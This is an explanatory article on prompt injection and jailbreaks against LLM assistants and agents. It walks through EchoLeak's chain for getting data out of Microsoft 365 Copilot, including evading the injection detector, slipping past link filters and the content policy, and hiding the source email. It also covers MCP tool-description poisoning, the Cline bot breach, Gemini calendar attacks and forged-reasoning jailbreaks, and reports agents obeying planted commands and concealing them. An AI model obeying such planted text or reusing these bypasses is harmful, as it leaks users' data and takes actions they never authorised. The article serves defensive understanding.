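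### Cost and breadth instead of a success rate

Attack success rates can make similar defences look almost perfect or useless, depending on whether they count attempts or systems. Cunningham and colleagues' last test found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.0005% of attempts, while the AI Security Institute broke 100% of the systems it tested. An attacker who finds one working method can reuse or publish it, so a low rate per attempt is not very reassuring. Counting broken systems also hides whether breaking one took ten minutes or seven hours.

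Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any developer at present. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use so that it could shut down any that succeeded. Higher costs deter some attackers and give the developer more time to notice the rest.

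The time an attack takes is a useful measure of difficulty only if the tester's skill, tools and target are known. The AI Security Institute warned against comparing the hours it spent on Fable 5 with its earlier results, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long hacking tasks. Seven hours for an expert using a new method is also a poor guide to what happens after someone posts that method online.

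Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which takes some of this into account. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

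Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone knew of the flaw, but the same output would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

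## How can an email or web page hijack an assistant without a jailbreak?

An attacker can hijack an assistant by putting an ordinary request into something the assistant will read. The request might be to find a file or add a link to an answer. The assistant does such things for its user every day, so nothing in the request would trigger the safety filter. In the best-documented case, EchoLeak, researchers showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data out of a company. They had to get past several other defences, but they didn't have to overcome a refusal.

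### How planted text becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the week's messages about a contract, and one of them contains a stranger's request to send the latest price list to a certain address. The model receives both requests in one sequence of tokens.

With s, u and d again standing for the system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved data, the model chooses each new token yₜ using the probabilities

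P(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar can affect the result, including the stranger's email in d. The developer wants d to affect the content of the summary but not the choice of tool calls, and the formula doesn't separate the two. Training makes the model likely to produce a tool call after a clear request. Role labels should make the call less likely when the request comes from an email, but they only shift the probabilities, and text that reads like a user's request can shift them back.

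Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A payment is a routine action for an agent whose user lets it buy things.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the query separate from the user's data. Suppose a shop's staff look up orders by surname. The program first sends the database a query for matching orders, with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this query before it receives the surname, so it only compares whatever was entered with stored surnames, even if the text is a valid command.

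A language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. The post gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. If a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, the model may follow that instruction.

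Developers can mark which text is data, try to detect injections, or train models to prioritise some instructions. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. They can make an attack less likely to work, but they don't rule it out the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. David C's post therefore warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

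The two problems also differ because a database can treat a surname purely as data, without letting it influence how the search works, while CV-screening software is useless unless the CV influences the score. Even a model that never obeyed commands in a CV would have to let the candidate's words affect its judgment, and a dishonest candidate could exploit that.

The NCSC's argument is a judgment about current models, and David C says only that there is a good chance that no complete fix will appear. The argument applies more to the model than to the whole application, since a developer can withhold powerful tools from a model that reads strangers' emails. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak, was somewhat more hopeful about the models. In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Gruss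 pointed to research on helping models tell instructions from data.

The comparison with SQL is still useful as a warning about timing. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before accounting for prompt injection.

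### The assistant as a confused deputy

The stranger who wants the price list can't log in to the user's mailbox, but the assistant can. When the assistant sends the file, the mail server accepts the request because the login is valid and the action is permitted. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

In conventional software, a programmer can usually prevent this by making the program check who made each request and apply that person's rights. An assistant can't do this reliably, because its tool call may result from the user's words, the stranger's words or both. That is why the NCSC post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". It advises assuming that the worst result of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

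An attacker can also trick an assistant into misusing its authority without writing any text for the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension start the assistant's built-in tasks by faking the user's click.

### EchoLeak: getting the email to the model

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal some of that material. They published the method in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

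The attacker did not need access to Copilot, which only employees could use. Anyone could email an employee, and Copilot might later retrieve that email as background for an answer. As far as the researchers knew, no setting available to the company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

The first obstacle was Microsoft's injection detector, which examined incoming text for instructions aimed at the model. An email that told Copilot by name to ignore its instructions would probably have failed. The researchers instead wrote the instructions as if they were for the employee who received the email, and never mentioned AI, and the detector let the email through. Ravia says that such detectors need a lot of training data because injections can concern any subject and take any tone, and that good examples of real ones are scarce.

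Better data would help only up to a point, because genuine office mail is full of similar requests.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. As McHugh puts it, a planted text that the application never retrieves is a dud. Many applications choose passages by converting each one, along with the user's question, into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They often compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

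similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and the application retrieves the passages with the highest values. A short email about one subject has only one vector, so the application is likely to retrieve it only for questions on that subject.

The researchers wrote a long email that Copilot would split into many passages. Each passage began with a heading on a different workplace subject, such as leave of absence or onboarding new employees, followed by the same instructions. In their trials, this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various subjects.

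The researchers had considered a more elaborate method, in which an attacker would randomly change characters in copies of one instruction so that the copies might spread across unrelated subjects. Using an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors, they found that such changes could reduce a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A language model might still interpret the altered text correctly. The researchers didn't use this method against Copilot because they didn't know how it converted text into vectors.

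The attacker then only had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot a question, such as how to apply for leave. Copilot would put the planted passage into the context with the company's own documents. Even if any one question was unlikely to retrieve the email, it could eventually reach the model as employees asked more questions.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. The employee did have to use Copilot, though. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on the disclosure, includes this requirement in its threat model and gives the example of asking for a summary of recent emails.

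### EchoLeak: getting the data out

The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's server records that text when someone requests the address. If Copilot's answer included such a link to the attacker's server, clicking it would send the attacker the information.

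The attack could reach only what was already in Copilot's context, which Ravia lists as the chat history, documents Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is narrower than some descriptions, in which Copilot searches the company's files at the attacker's request. The attack could still be serious, because an employee who asks about a confidential project brings the relevant documents into the context.

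Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before showing them. The filter recognised the usual form of link, with the address right beside the words to click on, but missed another valid form, in which the address appears elsewhere in the answer. This gave the researchers a working attack, but the user still had to click the link.

To avoid needing the user to click a link, the attackers had the model include an image, which the user's browser would request automatically, as in Johann Rehberger's 2023 attack on GPT-4V. Automatic loading was a convenience, not a safeguard. Copilot did have a filter that was supposed to remove outside images as well as links, but it missed the images for the same reason it missed the links.

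The browser then blocked the request. Microsoft had given the Copilot page a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load each kind of material. The attacker's domain was not an approved image source, but many Microsoft domains were.

The researchers looked for an approved Microsoft service that would forward a request to another site. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, that required no action by the employee. The browser requested an image through Teams, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's web address, which contained the stolen information.

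The attack used two confused deputies. Copilot could read company data, and Teams could receive requests from the Copilot page. The flaw in Teams was conventional, and a programmer could fix it by restricting which addresses the service will fetch. The problem in Copilot is the one the NCSC thinks may never have a complete fix. Ravia likens Copilot to a setuid program, which on Unix-like systems runs with its owner's rights even when a less privileged user starts it.

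The attacker also used the planted text to tell the supposed recipient not to mention the email, for compliance reasons. Copilot normally shows its sources, but it omitted this email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

### What the defences were checking

| Defence | What it checked or showed | How the attack got past it |
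|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Whether the email contained instructions for an AI | The instructions appeared to address the employee |
| Link and image redaction | Whether the answer contained outside addresses | The answer used a link format that the filter missed |
| Content security policy | Whether the browser could load an image from the domain | An approved Microsoft service passed on the request |
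| References to sources | Which documents Copilot had used | The email told its reader not to mention it |

None of these defences checked whether the content was harmful. A content classifier for weapons advice or threats would have found neither, because the email contained a staff guide and the output answered a workplace question. The stolen data was confidential, but the employee who asked the question was entitled to see it.

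The model's tasks were also ordinary. An employee could ask it to select information from documents and format a link. Ravia doesn't report testing the same request made openly by an employee, so we can't be sure that Copilot would always have complied. But no step in the attack was designed to overcome a refusal. Stricter safety training probably wouldn't have changed the model's behaviour, but a link filter that recognised every format would have stopped the attack.

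The attack was not easy to develop, even though it needed no jailbreak. Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. A real attacker would have needed to find all the same gaps, although anyone could have reused the method once it was known.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for what the email did. An instruction from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad to guide the design of defences, whereas naming the stack overflow, a particular kind of memory error, let programmers develop a protection specifically for it. A warning sign of a scope violation could be an email from outside the company that refers to information beyond its own contents.

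Checking whether an email asks for information outside itself seems more useful than searching for suspicious phrases, because the attacker can reword the email but still has to ask for the data. However, a client who asks for "the latest version of our contract" is also referring to information outside the email, so a defence based on this check would need to know whether the user wanted the request carried out. Aim sold protection based on the idea, so it had a commercial interest in presenting scope violations as a separate problem.

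### Dates, victims and a later repeat

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, but more problems emerged in May, according to Gruss's account in Goldman. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Aim told SC Media by email that its severity was 9.3 out of 10 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

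No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Victims would have had little chance of noticing the theft, so this finding relies mostly on Microsoft's statement. Microsoft was well placed to check, though, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

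Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in real use, though the researchers had only built a working demonstration. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. According to Ravia, it differed from those attacks because the user didn't have to direct Copilot to the attacker's document and there was no tight limit on what data the attack could take.

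Willison calls the combination behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Fixing a link filter closes one way to send data out, but the combination remains if there is another.

Copilot had another such flaw a year later. Varonis, a data-security company, described an attack called SearchLeak in June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. A web address for Copilot's search page could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran when someone opened the link. The answer included an image, and the browser requested it before Copilot's filter removed it. The request went through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list.

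Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak put the attacker's text where the user's own request belonged. Training a model to distrust retrieved emails would do little against it, because the text didn't arrive in an email. The victim had to click a link, however. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored the flaw at 6.5 because of the click, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because it assumed no user action was necessary.

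### Instructions in a tool's description

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description. Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic. The program that provides a tool, called an MCP server, sends a description of what the tool does and how to call it. The application puts this description into the model's context, often without showing the user the full text.

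In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with Cursor, a popular coding agent, in its *MCP Security Notification*. The demonstration used a malicious tool that supposedly added two numbers but also accepted a text note. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files, put their contents in the note, and talk to the user about arithmetic instead. One file held settings that often include passwords for other services, and another held a key for logging in to other computers. Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the tool.

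Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the confirmation window showed a simplified summary and hid the note that contained the key, so the user could not see what they were approving. A permission check like this protects users only if it shows them the relevant details.

In another experiment, the attacker's tool didn't need to run. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description gave a false technical reason why all email had to go to a particular address first. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. In the conversation, the change was visible only in the details of the tool call.

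These demonstrations used tools built for the purpose, and Invariant Labs sells protection for agents. The demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would succeed. But the second experiment involved nothing that a safety filter would normally block, because choosing a recipient is part of sending any email. It's less clear whether the same is true of the request for a login key, since a cautious model might refuse to send one to an outside service even if the user asked.

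Tool descriptions are harder for an assistant to distrust than emails. An assistant can summarise an email without obeying anything in it, but it has to follow a tool's description to use the tool properly. If the description requires dates in a certain format, the assistant should use that format. An attacker's instruction in the description looks like another such rule.

A user's approval may not protect them for long, because the operator of an MCP server can change a tool description after the user has approved it. The problem has also spread beyond coding agents. Google's Chrome team has warned that attackers could manipulate agents through tools offered by websites (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

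### A coding agent that installed a package

EchoLeak had no known victims, but a similar flaw in the project behind Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, probably led to a breach in February 2026. In December 2025, Cline's developers had set up a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub, the website that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the bot could run commands on the computer where it worked.

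In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan writes that the title of each report went directly into the bot's prompt. Khan tried a title that described a tool error and asked the bot to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed it in every trial on a copy of the project. Coding agents routinely install packages, and the address appeared to belong to Cline's own project, although an attacker could control the code behind it.

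The package could contain a script that ran automatically during installation. The model had no chance to inspect the script, so it couldn't have refused based on what the script did. A content classifier that read the title would have found only a request to install software.

From that point the attack used conventional methods. The bot didn't have permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could replace those files, wait for the next build and steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

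Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply, so Khan published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within half an hour. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, its staff then deleted the wrong credential and left a stolen one active. On 17 February someone used the stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours, and the company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026).

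The altered version did little damage. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for, and Cline found no other changes. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the bot the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that the intruder had used it.

Cline concluded that letting a model with command access read reports from strangers amounted to giving every GitHub user that access. This matches the NCSC's advice to assume the worst case. A later attack on Anthropic's coding agent suggests that even a correct refusal by the model might not have been enough to protect Cline. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* (2026) reports that Rehberger ran code through the agent in up to 80% of attempts by exploiting what it did after refusing to run a suspicious program.

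## When does a planted instruction also need a jailbreak?

A planted instruction also needs a jailbreak if the assistant would refuse it from anyone, including its own user. Some researchers describe a jailbreak as a normal stage of attacks on LLM applications, but few of the cases they have documented clearly involved one.

### Two emails to the same assistant

Suppose a stranger sends the email assistant two messages. The first asks it to send the latest price list to an outside address. The second, from the earlier example, asks it to mail a napalm recipe to everyone in the address book. Even if the model accepts both as instructions, it will probably refuse the second.

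Some invented rates show how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant reads half of the stranger's emails, and the model treats 10% of those as instructions. A thousand copies of the first email would then produce 50 thefts. If the model also refuses 95% of requests for napalm recipes, a thousand copies of the second email would succeed only two or three times.

The stranger can add a jailbreak to the second email, but getting it to work is harder than it would be for a user typing directly to the assistant. The user sees each refusal and can reword the request, while the stranger usually can't see what the assistant did and has to send another email for each attempt. However, the stranger could open an account with the same assistant and practise there until the wording works.

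*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a jailbreak as a user's request for an objective outside the set an agent may pursue. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates this condition from "source authorization", which is whether the command came from someone entitled to give it. The napalm email fails both tests, while the price-list email fails only source authorization.

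These definitions concern what an agent ought to allow. A real agent may do something outside O without any jailbreak.

### How often refusal gets in the way

Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often when they act as agents than when they chat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model controlled a web browser, they succeeded 74% of the time without a jailbreak.

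GPT-4o is an old model, but some recent agents refuse even less. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical devices, with models including GPT-6-Sol. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded trial, even when instructed to write a prohibited slogan. Planted instructions succeeded in 82–91% of trials. Against these agents, a stranger with a harmful request might not need a jailbreak either.

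*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models as agents on 40 long computing tasks and planted instructions in the material the agents would read. These included instructions to upload a private login key, create an administrator account and add a backdoor to software. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across models, but no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. Most failures therefore had other causes. For example, an agent might ignore the planted text or use up its budget.

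GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as steps towards the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work might have noticed nothing wrong.

These rates depend heavily on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22% worked again.

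On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, classifiers designed to catch harmful chat reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Adding explicit instructions to the prompt not to follow planted text reduced it to 14.3%. A request to copy a file or change a setting may contain nothing that a chat classifier would flag as harmful. Refusal helps against injection only if the attacker wants something the safety filter blocks.

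Sometimes the attacker wants a refusal. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted text that makes an agent refuse legitimate work. Training a model to refuse more readily could make this attack easier.

### What the promptware kill chain counts as a jailbreak

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare prompts that hijack LLM applications to malware. They divide an attack into seven stages, though they acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge some of them:

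1. Initial access: an injection puts the attacker's text into the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets past limits on what the model is willing to do.
3. Reconnaissance: the planted prompt makes the model look for data and tools within reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a mailbox, a document or the assistant's memory, and can take effect again later.
5. Command and control: the assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker.
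6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money.

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Their tables list 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five. The 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. Many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations, so the counts don't measure how often criminals carry out such attacks.

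It is harder to tell how many of the attacks involved a jailbreak, because the main table has an entry under privilege escalation for 33 of the 36 cases, but only three of those entries name a jailbreak technique.

| Entry under privilege escalation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Control bypass | 12 |
| Instruction override | 10 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 2 |
| Semantic bypass (a request disguised as a picture made of characters) | 1 |
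| Other entries, such as automatic or delayed use of a tool | 8 |
| None | 3 |

The column is so full partly because Brodt and colleagues end the first stage, initial access, as soon as the attacker's text is in the model's context. Getting the model to obey the text falls under a later stage, even if the text asks for something harmless. Their defences against escalation include training models to rank instructions by source, which addresses who is asking, not whether the request is harmful. They also count system-prompt rules among the limits that a jailbreak overcomes.

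They call a successful jailbreak "the key to enabling the next steps" of the chain, but concede that "initial access alone may suffice" if the model would normally do what the attacker asks. EchoLeak, which McHugh classes as mainly capability abuse, supports this second point. The attack's entry under privilege escalation is "Auto RAG mix", which seems to refer to Copilot automatically combining the planted email with company documents. That explains how the attack reached the data, but it doesn't describe overcoming a refusal.

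If only the three named jailbreaks count as escalation, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to nine. This is a low estimate, because an entry such as "control bypass" could mean that the attacker overcame a refusal. Even so, seven of those nine attacks reached four stages without a named jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a jailbreak is the key to the later stages. In one of the seven, a web page got ChatGPT to save a note in its long-term memory telling it to keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions. ChatGPT also saves notes and reads web pages for its users.

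### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated attacks on assistants based on Google's Gemini model, using their own accounts. Nassi also co-wrote the kill chain paper, which gives this attack five stages. The attacker needed to know the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the invitation. In one version, the attack opened a window in the victim's home:

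1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. A central model, the orchestrator, passed the question to a calendar agent, which returned a list that included the title.
3. The title imitated the end of the list, so the rest of it looked like a new request. It told the orchestrator to wait until the user typed a common reply, such as "thanks", and then use the home-control agent.
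4. The victim thanked Gemini, and the orchestrator had the home-control agent open the window.

The delay bypassed a restriction in Google's design. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, so an attacker who hijacked the calendar agent couldn't control the window. But the orchestrator read the calendar agent's output, so the planted text could stay in the conversation until the victim's next message, when the orchestrator itself started the home-control agent.

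Other versions turned on a boiler, deleted a calendar event, or opened a website that recorded the phone's approximate location. One started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. Nassi and colleagues used two invitations to steal the titles of the victim's meetings. One had Gemini write a web address containing the titles, and the other had it open that address.

A user could ask Gemini to do any of these things, so these versions probably needed no jailbreak. In another demonstration, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by violent abuse. Many models would refuse to write that for a user. The title worked much like the others and gave no reason why the abuse was acceptable. Nassi and colleagues don't report making the same request openly, so it's unclear whether the attack overcame a refusal or the assistant would have complied anyway.

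Researchers disagree in published analyses about which part of the attack was the jailbreak. In their main table, Brodt and colleagues list delayed tool use as the privilege escalation. In their appendix on the Zoom version, they instead cite the claim in the calendar event's title that Gemini had a new role opening links. They also describe the delay as a way to evade defences during initial access. McHugh lists delayed tool use under alignment bypass, but gives the calendar attack as an example of capability abuse because the assistant already had permission to control the home and open Zoom.

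The delay got past a rule about which part of the system could start an agent, rather than a refusal by the model. A developer who treated the attack as a jailbreak and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests would probably leave the window just as easy to open. After Nassi and colleagues reported the problem in February 2025, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections.

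### Why planted text can pass for someone else's

The invitation's title worked because it looked like something other than a title. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this weakness is general. They say a model identifies the source of a text mainly by how it sounds, even when the application has labelled the text correctly, and they call this role confusion.

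To measure it, they took ordinary web text and put identical passages under five labels: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself. For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe's score for reasoning is

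CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that some models write before they answer. The probe gives similar scores for the other roles.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for CoTness with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and still 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's text. They also labelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the messages still scored 76–88% as user text.

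If models recognise their own reasoning by its style, an attacker can forge it. Ye and colleagues used another language model to write short passages that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They added these passages to 313 harmful requests and tested them on six OpenAI models. On average, about 60% of the requests succeeded. The rates were 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. Without the forged reasoning, the rates were 0–4%. Standard jailbreaks did no better, though those figures came from OpenAI's own reports rather than the same test.

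The style of the passages mattered much more than the quality of their argument. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. But when Ye and colleagues rewrote the passages in ordinary language and kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a more detailed test on one model, replacing just one common phrase, "The user", lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%.

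Willison (2026) describes later research that used real reasoning instead of a forgery. AI companies sent customers encrypted records of their models' reasoning, which customers could pass to another model from the same company. The researchers got one model to reason about uploading a file and gave the record to another model, which was then much more likely to upload the file. Labeling the text correctly would not have helped, because it really was a model's reasoning, just from a different conversation. The companies have since blocked the researchers' attacks.

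Forged reasoning also worked when Ye and colleagues planted it in a web page. They asked an agent to summarise the page, which contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% on one, and adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

In these trials, the planted text had to overcome both barriers. In one transcript, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then accepted the forged conclusion that it was. In attacks of this kind, the command scored 51% as user text, and the forged reasoning scored 84% as the model's own. The model apparently mistook the command on the page for a request from its user, and the forged reasoning for its own decision to approve that request.

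These success rates are much higher than those in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. But the competition counted every failed variation as an attempt, and an attack succeeded only if it also concealed itself.

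The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 626 attempts to get harmful answers in chat, the success rate rose from 9% for the passages that scored lowest as reasoning to 90% for those that scored highest. For agents, Ye and colleagues put the same upload command inside 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command scored higher as user text.

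A smaller experiment also suggests that framing matters when the payload stays the same. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 20 scenarios. A plainly worded planted instruction succeeded in five, while one that assigned the model a new persona succeeded in 15. Rashidi reports no significant effect, but compared each wording only with a third that appealed to authority. Comparing the first two directly gives a p-value of about 0.004 on Fisher's exact test, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

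Many of Rashidi's payloads asked for ordinary actions such as sending an email, so the persona may have helped mainly by making the model treat the text as an instruction rather than by overcoming a refusal.

### What a shared cause would change

If both kinds of attack rely on role confusion, a stranger with a harmful request may need only one trick. Forged reasoning can make a planted command look legitimate and also keep the model from refusing it. The estimate of two or three successes for the napalm email would then be too low, because it was based on the model still refusing 95% of the requests it accepts as instructions.

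The evidence for a shared cause is good but narrow. Ye and colleagues ran their probes on four moderate-sized models and tested two families of attack, leaving open whether others work the same way. They studied only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, and acknowledge that jailbreaking is broader. The grandmother story, for example, comes from a real user, and a model can correctly identify the user as the source and still comply. Ciphers and requests split into harmless-looking pieces don't depend on a mistake about the source either.

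Even if both kinds of attack had the same cause, they would still need separate defences. Correctly identifying the source of every text could protect a model from forged reasoning but might not protect it from the grandmother story. A model that never produced harmful content could still send out the price list.

A developer might try to use refusal to stop injections as well as harmful requests, by training the model to reject anything that resembles a known injection, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues think current models already resist injections largely by recognising familiar attacks. They warn that a model trained this way has to treat every upload request as suspect, including its user's, because it can't reliably tell which requests came from the user.

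## Can a user misuse a model without tripping its safety filters?

A user can misuse a model without tripping its safety filters. Some requests are as useful to attackers as to honest users, and a model that answers them for one group will answer them for the other. A user can also split a harmful task into parts that the model accepts separately. Many agents still carry out a substantial share of openly malicious tasks, so the user may not need a trick. In June 2026, Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over whether one ordinary-looking request counted as a jailbreak.

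### "Fix this code"

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's hacking classifiers soon after the model's release on 9 June. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request, described the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

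Asking a model to fix code could help an attacker because a fix can reveal a flaw. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them. Suppose the repaired version of a program checks the length of a username and the original doesn't. Anyone who compares the two versions knows where to look for a weakness in unrepaired copies.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about the finding on 11 June. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

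The government held that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official added that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. Reuters saw a copy of the order, which cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

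Anthropic replied that the government had described only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", one that works on a limited range of requests. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test fixes, but the two accounts may describe the same code, since one way to test a security fix is to try the attack it should prevent.

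The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

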